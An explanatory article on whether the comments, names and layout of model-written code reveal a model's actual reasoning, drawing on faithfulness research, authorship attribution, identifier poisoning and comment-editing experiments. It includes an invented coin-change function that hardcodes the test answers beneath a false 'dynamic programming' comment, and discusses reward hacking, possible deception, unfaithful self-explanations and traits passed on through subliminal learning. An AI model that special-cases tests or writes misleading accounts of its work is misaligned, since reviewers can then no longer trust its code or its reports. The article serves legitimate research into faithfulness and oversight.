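# Can the surface form of model-generated code serve as evidence of the model's internal reasoning?

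## What would it mean for code to be evidence of a model's reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, including the text of programs. Besides instructions to the machine, a program contains features that help human readers, such as comments, layout and identifiers, which are the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and classes. These features make up the code's surface form. Python discards comments before running a program, and renaming variables consistently almost never changes what a program does. Yet programmers rely heavily on the surface form when they read each other's code. A variable called `memo` suggests that the author meant to save earlier results for reuse, and a comment about empty lists suggests that the author considered them.

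It is natural to read model-written code as a trace of how the model worked the problem out. Whether that inference holds depends on how the code's surface form relates to the model's internal computation. This computation is the numerical processing inside the network that produces the text, whether or not any of it is put into words.

### How a model writes a program

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a longer word, or a bracket. At each step, the network takes in every token so far (the request, any files that came with it, and whatever the model has already written) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. The model therefore writes a program from top to bottom, with a comment above a loop written before the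 loop and a function's name written before its body. The exception is when the model writes a second version or edits the file with a tool, since it can then add comments to code it has already written.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is working that comes before the final output. According to OpenAI's guide to the "harmony" format, its gpt-oss models write their working in a channel labelled "analysis" and their answer in one labelled "final", separated by a few marker tokens that the models also write. The network processes the working, then the code with its comments mixed in, as one sequence, and every token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), a study of generated code, accordingly treats comments as text that the model emits in the same pass as the code.

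The order in which a model writes things is weak evidence of what caused what, though. The network can select a method well before it writes any word describing it, because later steps use the numbers computed at earlier positions as well as the words there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues) points out that a model's stated reasoning does not necessarily cause its answer just because it comes first. Likewise, a comment does not necessarily cause the line of code beneath it.

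The harmony format also matters when a user asks a model to explain its code afterwards. OpenAI tells developers to drop the earlier chain of thought from the input once the model has given its final answer, except for reasoning around tool calls. If the user then asks "why did you write it this way?", the model's input contains the code and comments but none of the dropped chain of thought. Its reply is therefore a reconstruction, possibly a good one, that a different model could also attempt from the same code.

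### One function, three questions

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the fewest coins adding up to a given amount, and supplies three tests. The model returns this (the example is invented):

```python
def min_coins_dp(coins, amount):
    # Dynamic programming: build up the fewest coins for each amount.
    answers = {
        ((1, 2, 5), 11): 3,
        ((2,), 3): -1,
        ((1, 5, 10, 25), 63): 6,
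    }
    return answers.get((tuple(coins), amount), 0)
```

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Here it would mean finding the fewest coins for an amount of 1, then 2, then 3, and using earlier results to get later ones. The function instead stores the answers to the three tests and returns 0 for everything else.

Anyone who can read or run Python can check that the function's name and comment misdescribe what it does, without knowing anything about neural networks. With coins of 1, 2 and 5 and an amount of 12, the right answer is 3 (two fives and a two), but the function returns 0. Programmers call this kind of code special-casing, because it returns the expected answers for known test inputs instead of solving the general problem.

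It is much harder to tell how the model arrived at the function, because different processes could have produced identical code. The model may have copied the three expected values from the user's tests. It may have worked out each value in its chain of thought, perhaps by dynamic programming, and written down only the results. Or it may have been planning a general solution when it wrote the name and the comment, then switched to hardcoded answers at the third line.

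Another question is why the model chose to write this program and not another. If training rewarded the model for passing tests, the function may be a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the intended task. But the user may also have asked for a placeholder to be replaced later, or the model may have tried the general problem and failed. Asking why in this sense means asking what would have changed the choice, such as whether the model would have written the real algorithm if the tests had been hidden. A full record of the arithmetic behind each token would not directly show this. Conversely, someone could establish that the model special-cases whenever it can see the tests without knowing how it got the number 6.

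The false comment is not enough to establish intended deception, although readers easily infer from it that the program is defective and then that the model meant to deceive. The model wrote the comment before the stored answers, so the comment may describe a plan that the model dropped one line later. Deception is also possible, and the code alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Faithful accounts and convincing ones

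*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an account is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An account can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about accounts that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and takes the explanation to be the real basis for the prediction.

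They also conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading a model's account of its reasoning, because a reader who understood the model well enough to check the account would not need it. A code reviewer who finds a comment clear, apt and professional has therefore judged only its plausibility.

The comment in the coin function misdescribes the program. A more common and more confusing case is a comment that describes the program correctly but not the process that produced it. If the stored answers were replaced with a loop that fills a table of amounts, the comment would describe the code accurately, but it still might not describe anything the model did. The coin problem is a stock exercise, and a model could reproduce the usual solution from the many copies in its training data without deriving it. The dynamic programming happens when a Python interpreter runs the finished function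 on some coins. Before that, the network picked the function's tokens, which it can do without carrying out the algorithm.

The same split has been found in a real model doing arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recounts measurements taken inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model got the answer partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers near those two, but when asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method correctly gives 95, but the model's account of how it got the answer left out the lookup.

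Barez and colleagues call an account faithful only if its reasoning is sound and it reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg leave correctness out of their definition, arguing that one should be able to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Their definition suits code better. If a model recalls an algorithm incorrectly and describes that incorrect version in a comment, the comment is faithful even though the program is broken, and it would help a reviewer.

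A one-line comment leaves out nearly everything about the computation that produced a function. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to studies that count a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it fails to mention something that influenced the answer. The objection applies even more strongly to comments, which nobody expects to be complete. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a strict yes-or-no standard would fail every method, and faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. On that view, a comment can faithfully describe the choice of method even if it omits the rest. An omission is harmful mainly when it leaves out the factor the reader cares about, for example that the model copied its answers from the tests.

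### The human precedent

Post-hoc rationalisation is the justification of a result that was reached by other means. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic evidence that people do this sincerely and often. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when giving a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said that the brand was well known or that their mothers used it.

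Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their own behaviour mostly rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than on introspection. Their report is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. This account fits especially well with an experiment in which students read a passage from a novel and said that certain descriptions had heightened its emotional effect, although cutting those descriptions made no difference. Other students, who had read the passage without the descriptions, predicted almost exactly the same effect, so having read them added nothing to the first group's reports.

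Nisbett and Wilson state most of their paper's limits. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions about what would matter turned out no better than their subjects'). Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A stimulus that changed the outcome need not have been the most important cause, so a subject who named another reason may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson also did not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who were trained or were interrupted in the middle of a task. Psychologists did not settle the matter quickly. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, took Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon, who defended some kinds of verbal report, as typical of the polarised positions on introspection.

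For language models, all this is only an analogy, though a suggestive one. Their training text is full of human explanations of human code, which are a rich source of plausible causal theories. Experiments would have to test whether models draw on those theories when they explain their own work, separately for each kind of explanation. Lanham and colleagues also point out that post-hoc reasoning, written after the conclusion was fixed, can still be faithful. For example, a model may settle on dynamic programming before it writes the words "dynamic programming", and those words may still correctly report its choice.

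### How far a comment should move a reader

If faithfulness comes in degrees and a rationalisation may happen to be true, then asking whether a comment can be trusted is too blunt. A more useful measure is how much the comment should change what a reader believes. Probability theory has an exact answer in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

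posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1.

A reader of the correct coin function may want to know whether the model derived the method from the problem or recalled a template. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model writes "dynamic programming" in a comment 90% of the time when it derived the method and 60% of the time when it recalled a template. The comment then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 in favor of derivation. A reader who initially thought derivation was 50% likely has prior odds of 1, so seeing the comment raises the odds to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

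The comment is therefore weak evidence, but it isn't misleading, because it describes the program correctly in both cases. A reader who moves from 50% to 60% has moved by the right amount, while one who becomes 95% sure that the model reasoned its way to the method is overconfident. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of 19, so with the 90% figure unchanged, the model would have to write the comment in fewer than 5% of the recalled cases. On these numbers, a missing comment is stronger evidence than a present one. Its ratio is 0.10 / 0.40, or one quarter, which lowers the reader's confidence from 50% to 20%.

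The two percentages are rates over many runs, so they can't be estimated from a single program. The same model can respond to the same prompt with different code and different explanations on different runs, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating the output of one run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. The ratio also depends on which hypotheses the reader is comparing. A model may write "dynamic programming" 1.5 times as often when it derives a solution as when it recalls one, but if it writes the phrase equally often for reward hacks and placeholders, the phrase doesn't help the reader tell those two apart.

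A false account can still carry information. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a model writes "handles all cases" above 30% of its special-cased functions and 10% of its general ones. The comment is false when the function is a table of stored answers, but seeing it triples the odds that the function is special-cased. A reader who put that chance at 10% should now put it at 25%. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme version, a system that claims to highlight the words behind each of its answers but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting never reflects the model's reasoning, but it still helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to warn against treating usefulness as proof of faithfulness, but it also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful.

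There is evidence that models' real explanations, though imperfect, carry information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer when one or two details of the case changed, once with the explanation and once without. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' unaided accuracy and a perfect score. They also helped more than explanations written by outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger. This differs from the result with the novel, where outsiders guessed exactly what the readers reported, and gives some reason to think that models' accounts of themselves contain more than generally plausible theory.

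Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

None of these tasks involved code, and the test has a limit that matters especially for code. An explanation can help an observer predict the model's answers by naming the right factor, such as the patient's age, even if it misdescribes or omits how the model used age in its computation. The observer would then learn why the model answered as it did, but not how it reached the answer. For the coin function, the equivalent would be a comment that let a reader predict what the model writes when the user changes the tests.

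## What else explains the names, comments and layout that a model produces?

The comment in the coin example was only weak evidence of how the model had worked. The example's percentages were invented, but there are good reasons to expect real ones to be close together too. Models pick up conventions from human code, copy names from the prompt, follow style instructions, and have habits of their own. Any of these can produce the same text however the model reached its solution. To the extent that they do, they push the likelihood ratio towards 1, at which the text isn't evidence either way.

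### Conventions and instructions

Programmers who solve the coin problem with dynamic programming often call their table of stored results `dp`. A model that has learned from their code will probably use the same name whether it works out the method from the problem or reproduces a familiar solution. If the name appears in 95% of derived solutions and 94% of recalled ones (again, invented figures), the ratio is 1.01, and the name is almost no evidence of derivation. An unusual name may be stronger evidence, but rarity alone is not enough, because a name that appears in 2% of derived solutions and 2% of recalled ones has a ratio of 1.

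There is indirect evidence that models converge on stock solutions. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of four models had written a program. In five of six task categories, it did worse on easy problems than on hard ones, while in the sixth, string processing, it did slightly better. For mathematics and logic, its F1 score (a measure that counts both false alarms and misses) was 85% on easy problems and 90% on hard ones. Guo and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that easy problems have standard solutions that look almost identical whichever model writes them.

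Convention may also help explain why models write false comments. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had three models document 180 existing Java methods and checked all 540 comments by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained an inaccurate statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model. In one case, GPT-3 wrote that a method throws an exception when a certain parameter is not positive, but the code it was given returns NaN ("not a number"). Java documentation usually lists the exceptions a method throws, so GPT-3 may simply have filled in the expected line.

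These figures come from models that are now several generations old, although *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (2025) still treated hallucinated content in model-written comments as a problem to reduce. The figures also concern comments on other people's code, and a model may do better or worse when it comments on its own program as it writes. The finding that errors were hard to spot from the text is more likely to still apply. Kang and colleagues tried nine automatic checks on GPT-3's comments, including asking GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code, and none gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments. Tests that a model wrote from each comment did better because they checked the comment against the running program.

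Style instructions can stop a comment, or its absence, from being evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a project's style guide requires a comment above every function naming its algorithm, a model that obeys will write "dynamic programming" above the correct coin function whether it derived the method or recalled it, so the ratio drops from 1.5 to 1. If the guide bans comments, an obedient model will omit the comment either way, so the reader should stay at 50% instead of dropping to 20%.

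People who read the code later often can't see the prompt, so they have to allow for instructions they don't know about. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the project banned comments, the ratio for a missing comment becomes

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79

which lowers a belief of 50% to only 44%. Experimenters can avoid the problem by fixing the instruction themselves. Guo and colleagues gave each model the same 2,869 programming problems under two sets of prompts, one forbidding comments and the other requiring them, and deleted any comments that remained in the first set. Whether a program in their collection has comments therefore depends on the researchers' procedure and on nothing that happened inside the model.

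### Names copied from the prompt

If the user's tests call a function named `min_coins_dp`, the model has to use that name or the tests will fail. The name is then equally likely however the model solved the problem, so it isn't evidence of the method. A model may also keep a name from its input even when the name is wrong and the same answer correctly describes what it refers to.

In a case study on Claude Opus 4.6, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that misleading names can survive when a model makes obfuscated code readable again. Guzmán Lorenzo planted wrong names in two JavaScript programs and then obfuscated them, which means rewriting them so that they still run but are hard for people to read. The obfuscation tool tangled the order of execution and moved the names into an encoded list called a string table. Guzmán Lorenzo then asked the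 model to turn the result back into readable code.

One program was a physics simulation that lays out a network diagram by making its nodes push each other apart. Its repulsion setting was renamed `attraction`, and its damping setting, which slows the nodes down, was renamed `amplification`. The other program used A*, a standard method for finding short routes. Its heuristic, the estimate of the remaining distance, was renamed `penalty`, and the names for the places already searched and those still to search were swapped.

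When simply asked to deobfuscate the code, the model kept wrong names in all 8 baseline runs on the physics program and all 5 on the pathfinding program. It also kept them in another 5 out of 5 physics runs with the randomness of its word choice set to zero. Yet the same answers usually described the operation correctly. For example, the model might call a setting `attraction` and put a comment about the strength of the repulsion force next to it. Guzmán Lorenzo found this combination in 15 of the 17 physics runs where the model had kept a wrong name.

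The model kept the wrong names in every run, even when the prompt told it to verify them, to check that each one matched the mathematics, or to cross-check them because the string table might be adversarial. It took longer on these prompts (about 53 seconds, against 37 for the plain request). Guzmán Lorenzo reports 12 failures in 12 runs, but three of those runs used the plain request, so only nine tested an instruction to check.

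Changing the task made much more difference. These are the results for the physics program, with five runs for each request:

| Request | `attraction` in the code | `amplification` in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

On the pathfinding program, asking for a fresh implementation removed the wrong names in all five runs. The new versions kept the formulas and key values that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, such as a repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance, so the better names did not come from writing a different algorithm. With the middle request, the correct names appeared in every run, but often alongside the wrong ones.

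Guzmán Lorenzo tentatively suggests that a request to deobfuscate leads the model to work like a translator, preserving the decoded names as source text and adding its own reading in comments. The experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism, because a request for fresh code also frees the model from having to stay close to the original. The model arguably did the right thing by keeping the name `attraction` from the string table, even though it misdescribes the force. The table was the best available record of the original programmer's names, and someone recovering source code may want exactly those.

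Guzmán Lorenzo replaced "repulsion" with `combustion` and "heuristic" with `invoice`, and even these absurd names persisted in all five runs. But when engineering terms replaced all the physics settings, the model corrected them in every run. Whether the planted names together suggested another field seems to have mattered more than whether any one of them fitted its job. However, a coherent set of financial terms gave mixed results, so this rule is uncertain.

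The wrong names appeared in every baseline run, so a reader could not use them to tell whether the model had identified the force correctly in a given run. A reader who saw only `attraction` might conclude that the model had mistaken a push for a pull, while one who saw only the comment might conclude that it had the force right, and then trust the name as well. Neither the name nor the comment is enough on its own to show what the model "thought".

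The comment is better evidence, because the planted name could not have supplied the word "repulsion". But it doesn't show how the model arrived at that word. The model may have worked it out from the signs in the formulas, or it may have recognised a stock simulation in which nodes normally repel each other.

The study is small, with three to six runs in most conditions, nearly all on one model. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the results alone, without registering predictions in advance. The 15 of 17 result was scored by hand, by someone who knew which names were planted. A program scored whether names survived. When another model was used to check 20 of the program's results, 17 matched. In the other three, the second model found a wrong name that the program had missed, so the program may have undercounted. Guzmán Lorenzo also runs a website that uses this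 kind of poisoning to protect its code.

Obfuscated code is also an unusual input. In exploratory tests on readable code, Opus 4.6 overrode the misleading names every time, though each test was run only once. In a later pilot, Guzmán Lorenzo gave fresh copies of Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 readable code with wrong names and correct comments, and asked them to verify each name. They flagged wrong names in four of six runs but never fully corrected the code. The study therefore shows that names and comments in one answer can disagree, but not how often they do in ordinary programming.

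### Habits peculiar to one model

Some features of code reflect which model wrote it. Researchers measure this through authorship attribution, which means identifying an author from a text. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 4,000 C programming tasks and trained classifiers on the resulting 32,000 programs. Their best classifier distinguished GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With five models from different companies, it reached 95.4%, compared with 20% for guessing.

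Comments were the strongest single cue to which model had written the code. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them, one standard classifier's accuracy in telling the five models apart fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. In one of their examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote the same program to print a single line, but only GPT-4o added comments explaining the print statement and the return value. That difference is not a good reason to think GPT-4o reasoned more carefully about the task.

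Their 4,000 tasks came from 300 templates, so a classifier may have trained on near-copies of the programs it was later tested on. Guo and colleagues tested their classifier on 228 problems that were not in its training data. Across four languages, it reached an average F1 score of 92.9% on code without comments and 98.4% on code with them. The four models they studied differed in how long their identifiers were, how much they commented and where they put the comments. In Java, where programmers conventionally write `totalCost`, DeepSeek and Qwen used the `total_cost` style more often than Claude and ChatGPT did. A model's habits can therefore override a language's conventions, although neither explanation involves how the model solved the problem.

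Commenting habits carried over between programming languages. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on C, Go and Java and then tested it on Python. It identified the right model 70% of the time without comments and 93% of the time with them. Much of what the classifier used must therefore have been the way the models phrase and arrange explanations in any language.

A classifier can usually identify which model wrote a program even after the program's readable features are removed. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 models and used a tool that systematically shortens identifiers. Among five models from the GPT family, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.0%. Among all 20 models, where guessing would give 5%, the same classifier fell from 86.0% to 83.6% (the paper's abstract gives a higher starting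 figure of 88.5%). Results were nearly the same when they stripped out comments and spacing. The remaining features included how data moves between variables, which was more alike in programs by the same model than in programs by different models.

Tihanyi and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of "consistent reasoning", but a classifier would do equally well if a model reproduced its usual arrangements from memory. Consistency across programs shows that something stable in the model shapes its code, but that could be a way of solving problems or just a way of laying out the answer.

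These studies are a limited guide to everyday code, because the classifiers chose from a fixed list of models and neither Bisztray and colleagues nor Tihanyi and colleagues tested them against someone deliberately disguising a model's style. But the classifiers' accuracy is so far above chance that models clearly have their own habits.

A model's habits can mislead a reader who doesn't know which model wrote the code. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A writes an explanatory comment on 90% of its functions and model B on 20%, regardless of how they reached the solution. A derives its method 80% of the time and B 20%, and each recalls it the rest of the time. In a collection with equal numbers of functions from each model, 76% of the derived functions have the comment and 34% of the recalled ones do, so the comment is about 2.2 times as likely on a derived function. But a reader who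 knows which model wrote a function learns nothing more from the comment about whether the method was derived. The comment is evidence of which model wrote the function, and it bears on derivation only because A derives more often.

This also means that a reader can't safely carry a ratio from one model to another. A short comment is weaker evidence from a model that comments on everything than from one that rarely comments. Even for the second model, someone would have to find out whether it comments more when it derives a method or merely when the function is long.

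### Traits that nobody can read in the text

A classifier may use cues that a person wouldn't notice, and text can carry information about a model in a form that people can't read. In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, although the output never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025. They prompted a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it did an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "845, 778, 982". Then they trained a "student" model on the teacher's output alone. The student sometimes acquired the trait, for example naming cats as its favourite animal.

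The student acquired a liking for cats from the numbers, so the prompt must have changed which numbers the teacher wrote, even though nobody could find that liking by reading them. The sequences therefore carried information about the teacher's state without describing it. Programs could carry similar traces in their names, their spacing and the order of independent steps. If a model's code does, a suitable classifier or student might pick them up while a reviewer would see nothing unusual and would be no closer to knowing how the model solved the problem.

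It is unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers have shown it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so that explanation is hard to check for the GPT models. If it is right, whether a student model picks up a hidden trait depends on how the student is trained as well as on what the teacher wrote. A student's failure to pick up the trait would then not show that the teacher's text was free of traces.

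## Do the comments and names a model writes change the code that follows?

A comment that a model writes out of convention or habit can still affect the code that follows, because the model takes the comment as input while writing the rest. If it does, the comment helped produce the program, even if it poorly describes how the model chose the method.

### Order, and what editing a comment can reveal

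Here is the start of a correct coin function (again invented):

```python
def min_coins(coins, amount):
    # Store the fewest coins for every amount up to the target.
    best = [0] + [amount + 1] * amount  # amount + 1 means "not reachable yet"
    for coin in coins:
```

The first comment comes before the table, so it may have helped cause the table. The second comes after the code on its line, so it can't have caused that code. It could still affect later code, for example by making the model more likely to check for unreachable amounts at the end of the function.

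A comment written after the line it explains can still be accurate, like other post-hoc explanations. The same explanation may also have appeared earlier, in a chain of thought or a first draft, and influenced the line.

An early comment is only a possible cause. To find out whether it is an actual one, a researcher can change it, let the model continue, and see whether the program changes. Text is load-bearing if the model needed to write it in order to reach its result, so that changing the text changes the result. Different edits test different things:

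| Change to the comment | What a worse program would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete it | The model needed something in the comment |
| Corrupt one step | The code depends on what that step claims |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording matters as well as the meaning |
| Shuffle its lines | The order matters, as it would in a derivation |
| Replace it with unrelated text | The content matters, and other text can't stand in for it |

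Deleting a comment and corrupting it can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model would have written a correct coin function without a comment. If a researcher changes its comment to "take the largest coin first", the model may follow that faulty method. The corrupted comment then influences the code, even though the model didn't need the original. Deletion is the better test of whether the model needs a comment, but it can miss a comment the model was using if the chain of thought contains the same plan, because the model can use that instead.

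If paraphrasing a comment leaves the code unchanged, that result alone is uninformative, because it could occur whether the model uses the comment's meaning or ignores the comment. The tests are therefore most useful when combined and run on many problems, since one program can change by chance. Researchers have also used them on chains of thought, which are usually much longer.

### Comments borrowed from a stronger model

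*Talking to Itself While Coding* applies most of these tests to comments. Its researchers first checked whether commenting correlates with success, using 88 models' answers to LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. They scored the models by pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt.

Two models with nearly the same score could differ widely in how much they commented. Comments made up 0.1% of output tokens for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which scored 81.0%, and 71.4% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 81.5%. Among the 16 models that scored at least 80%, four used less than 2% of their tokens for comments and five used more than 30%. The amount of commenting also poorly predicted which problems a given model had solved. The correlation was stronger than 0.2, positive or negative, for only 22% of models.

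The researchers then sorted comments by whether they explained a choice or only described the code. Across 13 models, the better ones wrote explanations somewhat more often, but the pattern was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of comment at once. Among models that scored about 60%, explanations made up 18% of comment lines for one and 41% for another.

None of this rules out an effect from comments. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the models that write almost no comments, but it writes a long chain of thought before its program and may do there what another model does in comments. To test for an effect directly, the researchers had to control what the comments contained.

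They asked three strong models (Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) to begin each solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining the algorithm. They kept only the comments and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer, which the weaker model then continued as if it had written them. With four weaker models, this gave 12 pairings.

When the stronger model's own solution had passed the tests, its comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant in all 12 pairings and ranged from 8 to 26 points. In the baseline runs, the weaker models received the same prompt, which asked them to write an opening block of comments themselves. The gain therefore comes from the better comments, not just from the presence of comments.

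In one easy problem, a better comment supplied a formula that the model had got wrong on its own. Someone has typed a string and may have held one key down too long, and the program must count the strings they could have meant. For "abbcccc", the groups of repeated letters have lengths 1, 2 and 4. The right answer is 5, which counts the string as typed, one way to shorten the b's and three ways to shorten the c's. Qwen3-8B, working alone, multiplied the group lengths, which gives 8. A comment from Gemini gave the correct formula, which subtracts one from each length, sums the results and adds one, and Qwen3-8B then implemented it exactly.

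For the corruption test, the researchers had a model edit each of Gemini's correct comments so that it described a wrong solution. The edit changed the algorithm or one key step, and kept the length and the confident tone. On average it altered 2.3 of about 10 lines. These are the results on the problems that Gemini itself had solved:

| Weaker model | No borrowed comment | Correct comment | One step corrupted |
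|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

Of these 757 problems, Qwen3-8B solved about 406 without a borrowed comment and 536 with a correct one. With one step of the correct comment corrupted, it solved 365, 41 fewer than without a borrowed comment. The other three models solved about as many problems with the corrupted comment as without a borrowed one.

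Corrupting a comment removes a true statement and adds a false one. Another of the researchers' edits helps separate these two effects. They made the correct comments vague, replacing named algorithms and exact conditions with general descriptions but adding nothing false. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points and Seed-Coder-8B's by 5.3, less than half of what each had gained from the original comments. The comparison is rough because not every comment had a usable vague version. Corruption lowered the scores by 22.6 and 16.4 points, so much of the damage seems to come from the model following the false step.

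The wording of the comments mattered little. Paraphrasing them lowered each of these two models' scores by 1.0 point, which was not significant, and filling them with hedges like "maybe" and "I think" made no significant difference either. A reader who trusts a confident comment more than a hesitant one is relying on wording that hardly affected the models.

Shuffling the lines of a comment preserved 68% of the average gain. If the models had been using the comments as a derivation, in which each step depends on the one before, shuffling should have removed most of the gain. The researchers conclude that the lines work more like separate hints. This fits the string problem, where one formula was enough.

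A comment written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points on average, even though the weaker model still had the right problem in its prompt. Random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points. The difference was small but statistically significant, which suggests that the models acted on what the comments described. Most of the losses were on easy problems, which the weaker models could often solve without help.

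Comments from the stronger models' failed solutions made no reliable difference, but this is weak evidence because the weaker models solved only about 1% to 11% of those problems to begin with, so a bad comment had little room to lower that rate. The researchers rely instead on the corrupted and wrong-topic comments.

They also repeated the main tests on larger tasks, in which a model had to write a whole class inside an existing Java or C# project. In Java, comments from Claude Opus 4.7 that accompanied a working solution helped the weaker models, which gained 41 passes and lost 16. With comments for the wrong task, they gained 18 and lost 65. The differences in C# were in the same direction but small, because the models solved so few of those tasks.

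### Comments that a model writes for itself

The borrowed comments show that a model can use the result of a computation stated in a comment when it writes code. In the string problem, Gemini worked out that the terms should be added, and Qwen3-8B used that result. But the computation took place in a different network, and the comment gave Qwen3-8B information it did not have.

If a model has already selected a method before writing a comment that describes it, the comment is accurate but may be unnecessary for the code that follows. A comment can also affect the code without faithfully describing the model's reasoning. For example, a model might reproduce "use dynamic programming" from a familiar template and then write a table because the comment is there. Deleting the comment would change the code, even though the model never derived the method.

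If models tend to follow whatever comment stands above the code, the code will usually match the comment no matter who wrote it. The weaker models' programs often matched comments that another company's model had written. A close match is therefore a weaker reason to trust a comment than it seems.

To test whether models could write equally useful comments themselves, the researchers gave 14 models nine instructions about commenting, such as to comment densely, to explain the reason for each choice, or to put an explanation at the top. Of the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly with any of the instructions. Asking it for dense comments raised its score by 4.4 points, about 24% of the 18.1 points it gained on average from correct borrowed comments.

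Unsurprisingly, a weak model can't write the comment it needs. If Qwen3-8B's approach is to multiply the group lengths, a longer explanation will probably describe that multiplication. Its low recovery rate is therefore better evidence of what it can work out than of whether it uses its comments.

Stronger models sometimes gained more. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 69.1% to 76.3% when told to explain both what the code did and why. It fell to 55.4% when told instead to put a block of explanation at the top, although the same instruction raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.3% to 70.4%. In a further test, two models wrote a full plan before coding, either in the same answer or in a separate earlier step, and neither improved significantly.

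The nearest thing to a deletion test on a model's own comments was an instruction to write none. Four of the 14 models then did significantly worse:

| Model | Usual prompt | Told to write no comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 58.2% |

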